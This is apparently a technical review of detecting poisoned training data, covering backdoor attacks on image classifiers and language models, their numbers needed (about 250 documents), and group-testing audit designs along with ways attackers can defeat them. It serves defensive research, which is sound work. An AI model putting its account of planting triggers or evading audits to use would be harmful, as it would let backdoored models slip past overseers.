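Lin and colleagues planted poison in images and book reviews. In some tests, each item was a source, such as a website or a group of reviewers. The table gives the results, with the number of models calculated from their formula. Precision is the share of flagged items that were poisoned, and recall is the share of poisoned items that the method flagged.

| Data | Items | Poisoned | Training | Models | Precision | Recall |
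|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, invisible changes | 4,960 images | 10 | last layer only | 980 | 96% | 100% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 50,000 images | 50 | from scratch | 12,500 | 97% | 54% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 50,000 images | 50 | warm start | 18,700 | 98% | 87% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 49,970 images | 20 | from scratch | 2,500 | 95% | 59% |
| CIFAR-10, visible trigger | 49,970 images | 20 | warm start | 15,000 | 99% | 65% |
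| EMNIST digits | 3,578 writers | 10 | from scratch | 1,900 | 100% | 79% |
| ImageNet | 5,025 web sources | 5 | warm start | 740 | 100% | 78% |
| Amazon book reviews | 1,000 reviewer groups | 11 | warm start | 2,600 | 99% | 97% |

Nearly everything the method flagged was poisoned, but it often missed a large share of the poison. A counting argument shows that identifying 50 poisoned images among 50,000 takes at least 567 yes-or-no tests. The method trained about 22 times that many models from scratch and found just over half of the 50. Training is noisy, and many of the subsets held too much or too little poison for one more poisoned image to make a difference.

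A warm start means briefly fine-tuning the original model on each subset instead of training a new one. For the attack with 50 poisoned images, this cut the time per model from 108.5 seconds to 7.9. By our calculation, the 12,500 models trained from scratch took about 376 hours of computing, and the 18,700 warm-started ones took about 41.

But a warm-started model has already learned the backdoor and must unlearn it. Lin and colleagues say this usually requires removing all the poisoned examples, because even a few can preserve the backdoor. They therefore used smaller subsets, some with only 1% of the data. With 20 poisoned images and 2,500 models, recall was 59% when the models were trained from scratch and 0.8% when they were warm-started.

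Subset size matters just as much in training from scratch. When every EMNIST writer had a 50% chance of inclusion, recall fell from 79% to 8% with the same number of models. No single inclusion probability worked well for every attack, so Lin and colleagues use several.

Testing sources before individual items also helped. In one experiment, 15 of about 307,000 book reviewers were poisoned, and all 15 belonged to two of 308 groups. Lin and colleagues first looked for the poisoned groups and then for the poisoned reviewers within them, using the same 1,588 models for both steps. They found 60% of the poisoned reviewers with almost no false positives, but found none when they used the same number of models without the groups.

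Investigators can also use the models to study more than one incident. With three attacks planted in the same data, the method usually traced each misclassified image to the right set of poisoned examples.

### Removing clusters and searching without a known attack

An earlier method, *Poison Forensics* (Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues, 2021), groups training examples by their likely effect on the model. To find the poison behind one misclassified input, it calculates a gradient for each example, which estimates how the final layer's parameters would change if the model had not learned from that example. It then sorts the examples into two clusters by the similarity of their gradients.

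For each cluster, the method fine-tunes the model to give every class equal probability on that cluster while still fitting the rest of the data. This approximates a model that was never trained on the cluster. If the attack is at least as strong as before, the method clears the cluster. It then splits the remaining data and repeats the process until it can't clear any more clusters.

The procedure resembles binary splitting, but its success depends on the clustering. Suppose 5,000 of 50,000 images are poisoned. Training on a random half would leave out only about 2,500 of them, and the attack would probably still work with the rest. If clustering puts nearly all the poisoned images in one group, removing that group is enough to stop the attack.

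In one CIFAR-10 test, Shan and colleagues measured the model's loss on the attacker's label, which is low when the model strongly predicts that label. The loss was 0.09 at the start, 0.02 after they removed a clean cluster and 6.91 after they removed a poisoned one. Across nine combinations of attack and dataset, precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8%. Most runs took between a few minutes and three and a half hours on one GPU.

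These results are much better than those of Lin and colleagues, but the poison was easier to find in many of the tests. The standard backdoor attacks poisoned 10% of the training data, compared with 0.04% in Lin and colleagues' test with 20 poisoned images.

The poison that Shan and colleagues missed was also less harmful than average. In a test with physical objects as triggers, removing the missed examples lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08 percentage points, compared with 1.02 points for removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned examples.

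Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues (2023), in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks*, later used subset training to search for backdoors before anyone had seen an attack. For each of eight attacks on CIFAR-10, they trained 100,000 models on random subsets. They estimated how each training example affected the models' outputs on every other example, then searched for a group of examples that strongly supported one another.

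This search assumes that the backdoor is the strongest feature in the data. Khaddaj and colleagues argue that an assumption like this is unavoidable, because a trigger can be indistinguishable from an ordinary feature. They made a working backdoor by adding hats to photographs of cats. They also found that a tennis ball can act as a trigger in ImageNet without any tampering, because pasting one into another picture makes the model classify the picture as a tennis ball. A search for strong features could therefore flag harmless images.

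The first attempt used subsets that each held half the data, and it failed on an attack that poisoned 5% of the images. Each subset contained about 1,235 poisoned images, so a few more or fewer made no difference. The estimated effects scored only 60.9% at ranking poisoned images above clean ones, on a scale where 50% is guesswork and 100% is perfect. With subsets of 30% of the data, they scored 99.3%.

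Khaddaj and colleagues then removed the 20% of the training data with the highest final scores and retrained. Accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 13% to 83%, while accuracy on clean images fell from 87% to 83%. Only 5% of the data was poisoned, so at least three quarters of the removed images were clean.

### How many poisoned documents an attack needs

Subsets used to train image classifiers often contained too much poison, but a subset of a language model's corpus could easily contain too little for an attack to work. Souly and colleagues provide the best evidence on how much poison an attack needs.

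They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters on about 20 tokens per parameter, a common rule for efficient training. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. The corpora ranged from 6 billion to 260 billion tokens. For each of the eight combinations of model and corpus size, they trained three models with 100 poisoned documents scattered at random, three with 250 and three with 500, for 72 models in total.

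The attack was meant to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. Each poisoned document began with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger and 400 to 900 random tokens. To test a model, Souly and colleagues added the trigger to 300 prompts and measured how much this raised the output's perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable text is. An increase of more than 50 meant the text was noticeably damaged.

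The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 or 500 at every model and corpus size tested, raising perplexity by more than 200. The 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for the 600-million-parameter model, about 22 times their share for the largest model, so the attack's success depended on the number of poisoned documents rather than their share of the corpus.

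Two smaller sets of experiments gave similar results:

- **Switching language.** Souly and colleagues continued training Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, so that a trigger made it switch from English to German. The poison made up between 0.1% and 5% of the data, but success again depended mainly on how many poisoned examples the model had seen.
- **Obeying harmful requests.** They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to comply with harmful requests when a trigger was present. Raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 had little effect on the number of poisoned ones needed. GPT-3.5-Turbo behaved similarly.

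It took more poisoned examples to backdoor the Pythia model when many of them appeared in the same training step. Further training on clean data gradually weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues also found that their pretraining backdoors did not survive later fine-tuning, although they cite work in which backdoors persisted in larger models. A backdoor that is obvious after pretraining may disappear later, so an auditor should test for the behaviour at several stages of training.

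### Why small training pools would clear the poison

A calculation from these published results suggests that an ordinary cover-free design would fail if each pooled test were a training run.

Suppose a corpus of a million documents contains 250 poisoned ones, scattered at random, and the auditor uses the 992-pool design. Each pool holds 1/32 of the corpus, including about eight poisoned documents. The chance that any pool has more than 100 is practically zero. If 100 poisoned documents cannot plant the backdoor, fewer almost certainly cannot, so the models trained on the 992 pools would all look clean. Elimination would then clear every document, including the 250 poisoned ones.

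The smaller corpus is unlikely to make the test work. A thirty-second of the 13-billion-parameter model's corpus is about 8 billion tokens. Souly and colleagues tested corpora in this range, although with smaller models, and the attack failed with 100 poisoned documents even on 6 billion tokens.

The 992-pool design allows for only ten harmful documents, but raising d to 250 would make the problem worse, because a larger d requires smaller pools and this test needs large ones. At d = 250, the polynomial construction would need about 252,000 pools, each with 1/503 of the corpus and, on average, half a poisoned document.

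Training tests fail differently from tests in which a language model reads a batch of text. Adding harmless documents seems to do little to hide the poison, so there is almost no dilution in the usual sense. But the number of poisoned documents must reach a threshold, which lies somewhere between 100, where the test is negative, and 250, where it is positive.

A useful pool must contain close to the number of poisoned documents the attack needs to work. If an attacker plants 500 documents and the attack needs 200, the best random subsets hold about 40% of the corpus. If the attacker plants only 250, the best subsets hold about 80%. The auditor usually doesn't know how many documents were planted or how many the attack needs, and would have to try several subset sizes, as Lin and colleagues did.

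A numerical score might reveal more than a yes-or-no result. Eight poisoned documents could make gibberish after the trigger slightly more likely without producing a visible backdoor. Regression could in principle combine many such small changes, but they would have to stand out from the random differences between training runs. Souly and colleagues' experiments provide no evidence about effects that small.

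Training the models would take a lot of compute in any case. Compute is roughly proportional to the amount of training text, so the 992 runs would take as much as 31 runs on the full corpus. Lin and colleagues used between 8 and 48 times k log₂ N models. For 250 poisoned documents in a million, that would be about 40,000 to 240,000 models, each trained on around half the corpus if the auditor uses their settings for training from scratch.

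Using a small model could reduce the computation. The number of poisoned documents needed was about the same for all four model sizes, so an auditor could use a 600-million-parameter model to test a corpus meant for a 13-billion-parameter one. Each run would take about 1/22 as much computation as training the large model on the same text. Even so, 40,000 runs, each on half the corpus, would take over 900 times as much computation as training the large model once.

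### Leaving pools out instead

The auditor could instead train on everything except one pool and see whether the backdoor disappears. These runs are larger, so 992 of them would take about as much compute as 961 runs on the full corpus.

Leaving out 1/32 of the corpus removes about eight of the 250 poisoned documents and leaves about 242. The backdoor survives in every run if the attack needs only 200 poisoned documents and disappears in nearly every run if it needs all 250, and neither result helps locate the poison. The runs would differ only if the number needed were very close to 242, and even then they would show only which pools had slightly more poison than average.

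Leaving out a pool also means training on a subset, but a much larger one. It works better when the poison is concentrated. The table compares the two tests for several arrangements, assuming for simplicity that the attack needs exactly 250 documents and that each pool contains whole sources.

| Where the poison is | Train only on a pool | Train on everything else |
|---|---|---|
| 250 documents scattered | No backdoor in any run | No backdoor in nearly any run |
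| 250 documents in one source | Backdoor if the pool has that source | No backdoor if the pool has that source |
| 250 documents in each of two sources | Backdoor if the pool has either source | No backdoor only if the pool has both |
| 125 documents in each of two sources | Backdoor only if the pool has both | No backdoor if the pool has either source |

If each bad source contains enough poison to work by itself, training only on a pool is an ordinary pooled test, and a cover-free design can find the bad sources. If the attack needs every bad source, training on everything except the pool works better. Neither test is enough for all four arrangements.

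In the most favourable case, only one of 1,000 sources is bad, and 13 pools are enough to find it, with each source in five of them. The 13 training runs would together use about as much compute as five runs on the full corpus. Each pool would hold about 38% of the text, but the extra harmless text should not hide the backdoor, because every pool with the bad source would contain all 250 poisoned documents. This assumes that the auditor knows the trigger and that every training run gives the right result.

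### Scoring examples one at a time

Methods that score single examples avoid most of the retraining. One well-known method, the influence function, estimates how the trained parameters θ would change if example i were missing:

change in θ ≈ (1/N) H⁻¹ ∇L(i).

Here ∇L(i) is the gradient of the loss on example i, and H is the matrix of second derivatives of the average training loss. The auditor can use the change in the parameters to estimate the change in the model's behaviour. For a large model, H is far too big to invert directly, so programs use approximations.

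Influence functions did poorly in the older image experiments. Shan and colleagues got less than 69% precision and recall on a CIFAR-10 backdoor, and they stopped the ImageNet calculation after it had run for 15 days on four graphics processors. In Lin and colleagues' test with 20 poisoned images, only two had scores among the 190 highest.

Better approximations would not have fixed this, because Lin and colleagues also retrained models with single examples left out and found that many poisoned images had almost as little effect as clean ones. The remaining poisoned images kept the attack working, and they would also do so if the auditor left out a small pool.

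More recent work compares influence scores under different conditions instead of looking only at their size. In *Detecting Instruction Finetuning Attacks using Influence Function*, Li (2025) rewords test questions to reverse their meaning. This should usually reverse the influence of a normal training example, but the influence of a poisoned one may stay the same because it depends on the trigger.

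With one kind of rewording, Li flagged 653 examples, of which only 23 (3.5%) were poisoned. Li also tested six kinds on 1,000 film-review examples, 3.3% of them poisoned. Voting between the rewordings found 91% of the poison with no false alarms, and a method based on how much the scores varied found all of it with 66% precision.

Li presents the method as needing no knowledge of the attack, but for the test with one rewording, Li chose the 100 test questions with the most poison keywords. An auditor would not normally know those keywords.

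The six-rewording test took up to four hours on one A100 graphics processor with T5-small, a small language model. If the time grows in proportion to the number of examples, testing a million would take up to 4,000 hours. Retraining thousands of large models would take far longer, but scoring with larger models would also take longer than with T5-small.

False alarms matter more when poison is rare. The variance method wrongly flagged about 17 of 967 clean examples. At that rate, it would flag about 17,600 clean documents in the running example's corpus, compared with at most 250 poisoned ones. The voting method flagged no clean examples, but a sample of 967 is too small to rule out a false-alarm rate of 0.3%, or about 3,000 per million clean documents.

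Li could not run the six-rewording test on the larger TinyLlama model, which has 1.1 billion parameters, because the test needed too much memory. A simpler method found all the poisoned examples for that model, but with 5.9% precision. Since 5% of the examples were poisoned, the method must have flagged about 85% of the data, which is little better than flagging everything.

The table compares some of the results. The experiments used different data, attacks and hardware, so it gives only a rough picture.

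| Method | Share poisoned | Work reported or calculated | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lin and colleagues, CIFAR-10 | 0.04% | 2,500 models trained | 95% | 59% |
| Shan and colleagues, CIFAR-10 backdoor | 10% | 11 minutes | 99.5% | 98.9% |
| Li, voting, T5-small | 3.3% | up to 4 hours | 100% | 91% |
| Li, simple cut-off, TinyLlama | 5% | not reported | 5.9% | 100% |

Some filters work before any training. *Insider Training* (Draganov, Bhongade and colleagues) argues that checking a trained model is expensive because the developer must first complete a training run. It tests three cheaper checks on fine-tuning data. The first looks for words that are unusually common compared with a clean dataset, and the second looks for examples whose meaning is unlike anything in that dataset. In the third, a language model reads all the examples together to find suspicious themes, then checks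 each example separately against those themes.

Draganov and colleagues found it hard to catch poison consistently while keeping false alarms low. They tuned the word check to wrongly flag 5% of clean examples and the meaning check to wrongly flag 1%. In a corpus of a million documents, the checks would produce 50,000 and 10,000 false alarms. Some of their poison was designed to influence the model without mentioning its target, which leaves little for a reader to notice.

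A score that takes little compute can work well with a training run. The auditor uses the score to pick out suspects, then retrains once without them to see whether the behaviour disappears. Li did this with a model trained on mathematics problems, about 75 of which were poisoned. Only 15 of the 100 highest-ranked examples were poisoned, but removing all 100 stopped the attack without lowering the model's accuracy. About 60 poisoned examples remained in the data, so an auditor who wanted to identify every one would still have had most of them to find.

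## An adversary who spreads contamination

A cover-free design guarantees an exact answer only if at most d items are harmful. In earlier sections the auditor chose d by estimating how many harmful items there might be. An attacker who plants the harmful documents controls that number and can exceed any d by planting more.

The extra harmful documents still end up on the list of suspects, but so many harmless ones may stay on it that the auditor has to check hundreds of thousands of documents individually. If the auditor can't do that many checks, an attacker can get poison through this way.

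### What each extra document costs the auditor

The table gives calculated sizes for the polynomial design on a million documents, using the best k for each d. The last column gives the lower bound of (d + 1)² tests that Hu and Zhang proved for any cover-free design with fewer tests than documents.

| d | Tests | Pools per document | Share of a million separate tests | Minimum for any such design |
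|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 992 | 31 | 0.1% | 121 |
| 50 | 10,201 | 101 | 1% | 2,601 |
| 100 | 42,411 | 201 | 4% | 10,201 |
| 250 | 252,003 | 501 | 25% | 63,001 |
| 500 | 505,509 | 501 | 51% | 251,001 |
| 990 | 999,919 | 991 | 99.99% | 982,081 |

If an attacker raises the number of harmful documents from 10 to 250, the number that was enough for a backdoor in Souly and colleagues' experiments, the auditor needs about 251,000 more tests, or roughly 1,000 for each of the 240 added documents. The work of handling documents also grows. A cover-free design for 250 harmful documents can save work only if the fixed work in a test is more than 250 times the work of adding one document to it, by the condition a > db.

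For large enough d, no cover-free design needs fewer tests than there are documents. *New bounds on the number of tests for disjunct matrices* (Shangguan and Ge, 2015) proves that a d-cover-free design with fewer tests than items needs at least (15 + √33)/24 · d² tests, or about 0.864d². For a million documents, this rules out any saving once d reaches 1,076. Hu and Zhang's bound lowers this threshold to 999. Using separable designs instead raises it only to 1,000, because a d-separable design is also (d − 1)-cover-free.

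Shangguan and Ge also give a short proof of the (d + 1)² bound for designs that put every item in exactly d + 1 pools. We can ignore any item that has a pool to itself, because removing both the item and the pool still leaves more items than pools. Any two remaining items share at most one pool. If they shared two, the second item and at most d − 1 others would cover all of the first item's pools. Since there are more items than pools, the average pool holds more than d + 1 items, so some pool holds at least d + 2. No two of those items share another pool, and each is in d others, so the design has at least 1 + (d + 2)d = (d + 1)² pools.

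Hu and Zhang's proof covers designs that put items in different numbers of pools. The bound can't be improved in general, because whenever d + 1 is a prime power, there is a design with exactly (d + 1)² tests and d + 1 more items than tests. For d = 996, that design covers 995,006 documents with 994,009 tests. Testing the other 4,994 documents separately brings the total to 999,003 tests. The auditor saves 997 tests out of a million, but has to put nearly every document into 997 pools.

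### Thirty-two documents that fill every pool

An attacker who knows the pools can defeat the 992-pool design with far fewer documents. The design puts the document with polynomial f into pool (x, f(x)) at each of 31 evaluation points x. If f is a constant c, the document goes into pool (x, c) at every point. The field has 32 elements, so there are 32 constant polynomials, and their documents together occupy all 32 pools at each point. If those 32 documents are harmful, all 992 pools test positive and elimination can't clear any document in the corpus.

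Covering all 992 pools takes at least 32 documents, because each document is in only 31 pools. Adding the same polynomial to all 32 constants gives another set of 32 that covers every pool, and the whole corpus divides into 31,250 such sets.

The sets are easy to find if the auditor numbers the documents from 0 in storage order and uses the last five binary digits for the constant term. Each set is then a run of 32 consecutive documents that starts at a multiple of 32. If storage order follows upload order, anyone who uploads 63 documents in a row will fill one of these runs. A run could also be filled by accident, for example if a website's harmful pages are stored together.

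The pooled hashes from the frozen-corpus section have the same weakness. Someone with access to the storage could change one character in each of 32 consecutive documents, and none of the 992 hashes would match.

An attacker can also target a single harmless document. Ten harmful documents can cover at most 30 of its 31 pools, but eleven can cover all of them. If the auditor discards suspects without checking them, the attacker can use this to get someone else's document removed.

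### Shuffling the documents in secret

The auditor can prevent these attacks by renumbering the documents at random once the corpus is final and keeping the numbering secret until the tests are finished. A program can generate the numbering from a short secret key, so it takes almost no storage. For pooled hashes, the auditor has to renumber the documents when approving the corpus and protect the key for as long as the record is in use.

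Shuffling doesn't affect the guarantee for up to ten harmful documents, which holds for any numbering. When there are more than ten, shuffling moves the attacker's chosen documents to random positions. With 32 harmful documents, a harmless document's pool at a given evaluation point contains none of them with probability (31/32)³², or about 0.362, so it is positive with probability 0.638. All 31 of the document's pools are positive with probability about 0.638³¹, or nine in ten million. In a corpus of a million, that is about one false suspect, compared with nearly a million without shuffling.

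The protection runs out as the attacker adds documents. The table gives calculated averages for the same design.

| Harmful documents, shuffled | Harmless documents left as suspects |
|---|---|
| 32 | about 1 |
| 50 | about 800 |
| 64 | about 13,000 |
| 100 | about 270,000 |
| 250 | about 990,000 |

These figures are averages over the auditor's random numbering, unlike the guarantee for up to ten harmful documents. They hold for any set of documents the attacker fixed beforehand, but not if the attacker has the key or can still edit the corpus after learning the pools. The auditor should draw a new numbering for each audit, because published results could reveal which documents shared pools.

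As with the 405-test design, an auditor who keeps the pools secret can manage with far fewer tests. Bay, Price and Scarlett (2020), in *Optimal Non-Adaptive Probabilistic Group Testing in General Sparsity Regimes*, worked out how many tests a single round needs to identify k randomly placed harmful items with high probability. For large n, it is the smaller of n and

T = max{k log₂(n/k), k log₂ k / ln 2}.

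For 250 harmful documents in a million, T is about 3,000 tests, compared with 252,003 for the polynomial design. The true figure must be somewhat higher, because the formula leaves out smaller terms and the lower bound from counting is 3,347 tests.

### When harm is a fixed share of the corpus

Souly and colleagues' results suggest that a backdoor needs a roughly fixed number of documents, so poison can make up a smaller share of the corpus as corpora grow. The amount of ordinary offensive text, by contrast, probably grows roughly in proportion to the corpus, and an attacker with enough resources could increase the amount of poison at the same rate.

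Pooling has an absolute limit in this case, even if the auditor can choose each test after seeing the earlier results. Suppose each document is harmful with probability p, independently of the others, and let q = 1 − p. The auditor tests documents in pairs and, if a pair is positive, tests the first document alone. There are three cases:

- Both documents are harmless, with probability q². One test has cleared two documents, which saves a test.
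- The first is harmless and the second harmful. Two tests have settled two documents, since the second must be the harmful one, so there is no saving.
- The first is harmful, with probability p. Two tests have settled only one document, because the second could still be either, so the auditor has wasted a test.

Pairing saves tests on average only if q² is greater than p, which means p must be below (3 − √5)/2, or about 38.2%. Ungar proved in 1960 that at or above this prevalence, no other plan beats separate testing either.

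The limit is much stricter with a single round. Aldridge (2018), in *Individual Testing is Optimal for Nonadaptive Group Testing in the Linear Regime*, proved that if p stays fixed as the corpus grows, any one-round plan with fewer tests than items has a chance of error that doesn't shrink to zero. Van der Hofstad and colleagues still cited this as the standard result in June 2026.

The proof is about "totally disguised" items. An item is totally disguised if every pool it is in also contains some other item that is harmful. All of its pools then test positive whether or not it is harmful, so the auditor can only guess. In a pool of w items, an item is disguised with probability 1 − q^(w−1). This probability is lower in small pools, but with fewer tests than items the auditor can't put everything in small pools. Aldridge shows, by averaging over the items, that at least one of them is totally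 disguised with a probability that depends only on p.

The guaranteed chance of error can be extremely small. We calculate from Aldridge's formula that it is about 0.05% at a prevalence of 10% and less than 10⁻²³ at 1%. Aldridge notes that random designs may still be worth using at low prevalence.

The formula from Bay and colleagues gives a better idea of the practical limit. At 1% prevalence, a million documents need about 192,000 tests in one round, about 80% fewer than testing each document separately. The number of tests grows slightly faster than the corpus, so pooling eventually needs as many tests as separate testing. This happens at more than 10²² documents at 1% prevalence, but at only about 300,000 at 5%.

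The table gives the number of harmful documents in a million at which separate testing becomes as good as pooling.

| Plan | Limit |
|---|---|
| One round, guaranteed for every set | 999 documents, or 0.1% |
| One round, random set, small chance of error | about 45,000 documents, or 4.5% |
| Any number of rounds, guaranteed for every set | between 33% and 37% |
| Any number of rounds, random set | 38% |

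The second row is approximate. Bay and colleagues also give a simpler condition, k > n ln 2 / log₂ n, which puts the limit at about 3.5%. The two versions agree only for much larger corpora.

An attacker would need to plant hundreds of thousands of documents to reach the limits for several rounds, but only 999 to reach the limit for a guaranteed single round.

### Removing near-duplicates and grouping by source

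The auditor can also try to reduce the number of harmful items before designing the pools. If the attacker made 250 documents by copying ten templates, removing near-duplicates leaves ten harmful documents, so the 992-pool design is enough. Removing them may also leave too little poison for the attack to work.

This fails if the attacker varies the text. The poisoned documents in Souly and colleagues' experiments had little in common except a short trigger phrase. A filter that looks for documents with mostly the same text would probably miss all 250. An attacker could also use a language model to write 250 versions of a longer message in different words.

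Grouping by source depends on the documents' origin, not their content. In *Structure-aware combinatorial group testing*, Idalino and Moura (2022) studied designs in which the harmful items all lie in at most r of a set of known groups, with any number in each. Their examples include infections in school classrooms.

For r = 1, one of their designs has two sets of pools. With 1,000 sources of 1,000 documents each, the first set uses 13 pools of whole sources to identify the bad source. The second set has 1,000 pools, the first containing every source's first document, the second containing every source's second document, and so on. Once the auditor knows the source, these pools show which of its documents are harmful. The 1,013 tests can identify up to 1,000 harmful documents, which is more than any one-round design with that many tests could guarantee if the harmful documents might be anywhere.

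But the guarantee no longer holds if two sources contain harmful documents. By our calculation, the 13 pools then leave an average of about 80 other sources under suspicion. Idalino and Moura give a decoding method for such cases that marks some items as unknown instead of misclassifying them. They also describe weaker designs that identify the bad groups but not always the bad items in them.

Allowing for more bad sources helps only up to a point. With 1,000 sources, the (d + 1)² bound means that no guaranteed one-round design uses fewer tests than testing each source separately if 31 or more might be bad. An attacker with 250 documents could spread them over 31 websites or accounts, with eight or nine documents in each. Using 250 sources would be even more effective, since each would contain only one harmful document among its 1,000, and the auditor would have to search or discard a quarter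 of the corpus.

### Pools for clustered contamination

Harmful documents from different sources may still be related. For example, they might link to one another or share an author. Some recent designs use a graph, which is a set of items with lines between related ones.

Parida and Moura study the case in which at most two items are harmful and, if there are two, a line in the graph joins them. Their construction needs 38 tests for a million documents joined in a ring. If the two harmful documents could be anywhere, the best known bounds for large corpora suggest that between 62 and 110 tests are needed. The construction's guarantee fails if the attacker picks two documents that are not neighbours.

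Li, Chai and Zhang (2026), in *Graph-Aware Group Testing with Locally Clustered Infections*, allow for larger outbreaks. An infection starts from s sources and spreads along the lines of a contact graph until K people are infected, so the infected people form at most s clusters. Since fewer sets of people are possible, fewer tests may be enough. If nobody has more than D contacts, they estimate the minimum at about

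s log₂(nK / (s²D)) + K log₂ D.

The table applies this to 250 harmful documents in a million, assuming that each document is related to at most ten others.

| Separate clusters | Estimated minimum number of tests |
|---|---|
| 1 | 860 |
| 3 | 890 |
| 50 | 1,500 |
| 100 | 2,000 |
| 250 | 3,000 |

With 250 separate clusters, no two harmful documents share a cluster. The estimate is then the usual k log₂(n/k), so knowing the graph doesn't reduce it.

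Li and colleagues build each pool around one person and make others more likely to be included the closer they are to that person in the graph. A cluster of infected people then falls into fewer pools, which leaves more negative pools to clear everyone else. Their decoder starts with elimination. Among the explanations that fit the results, it then favors those with few infected people and few links between infected and uninfected people.

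They tested this on simulated networks of 1,000 people, about 50 of them infected, using 500 tests. The table shows how often three pooling methods, all using the same decoder, identified every infected person.

| Network | Each person joins each pool at random | Each person in a fixed number of random pools | Pools based on the graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 26% | 52.5% | 55.5% |
| Small-world | 61% | 80% | 80.5% |
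| Scale-free | 14% | 45.5% | 54% |
| Ten communities | 19% | 46% | 55% |

Most of the improvement over the first method came from putting everyone in the same number of pools, which doesn't require a graph. Basing the pools on the graph added 0.5 to 9 percentage points.

All the simulated infections started from one to three sources, so the experiments don't show what happens when contamination is scattered. Scattering could cancel the benefit and also cause the decoder to clear harmful documents. The decoder gives more weight to clustered explanations, so it might choose a wrong cluster over the true set of isolated documents. Elimination never clears a harmful document when the tests are accurate. An attacker who knows which relationships the auditor uses can avoid them by publishing documents that don't link to one another and come from unrelated accounts at different times.

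### Adding a second round

A second round is the most reliable of these defences because it doesn't depend on what the harmful documents have in common. Dorfman's scheme, with pools of 63, finds any 250 harmful documents in a million with at most 31,624 tests, an eighth of what the polynomial design needs for the same guarantee. The scheme doesn't need secrecy either, because 31,624 tests are enough even for the worst arrangement an attacker could choose.

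Secret overlapping pools reduce the number of tests further. Suppose the auditor puts each document in each pool independently with probability 1/251. For any 250 harmful documents chosen without knowledge of the pools, a formula in Li and colleagues' proof shows that elimination with 8,200 pools fails to clear about six harmless documents on average. With 5,000 pools, it fails to clear about 640, but testing those and the 250 harmful documents individually brings the total to only about 5,900 tests.

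Both plans are sized for 250 harmful documents. The table shows the calculated number of tests if the attacker plants more.

| Harmful documents | Dorfman's scheme, worst case | 5,000 secret pools and separate checks, average |
|---|---|---|
| 250 | 31,600 | 5,900 |
| 500 | 47,400 | 72,200 |
| 1,000 | 78,900 | 698,000 |

The overlapping pools need far fewer checks than Dorfman's scheme if the auditor has correctly estimated the number of harmful documents, but far more if the attacker has planted four times the estimate. In Dorfman's scheme, each extra harmful document adds at most 63 checks, so it is the safer choice for an auditor who has little idea how many documents an attacker planted.

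Further rounds limit the damage from a bad estimate. If the first round leaves hundreds of thousands of suspects, the auditor can pool them again instead of checking each one. Binary splitting, described in the first section, needs at most 3,500 tests for 250 harmful documents and at most 12,000 for 1,000, if the auditor starts with as many blocks as there are harmful documents. However, the corpus has to stay frozen until the last test is finished.

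If there is time for only one round, the auditor may settle for finding some of the harmful documents. *A Tight Scale-Locality Bound for Partial Detection in Non-Adaptive Group Testing* (2026) studies this problem when the number of harmful items is unknown. The auditor can run separate designs in parallel for 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on harmful items, and the paper proves that no randomised one-round method can do substantially better. A few of the harmful documents might reveal the trigger phrase, which the auditor could then search for in the whole corpus. An attacker can make this harder by using several triggers, although each may need its own 250 or so documents.
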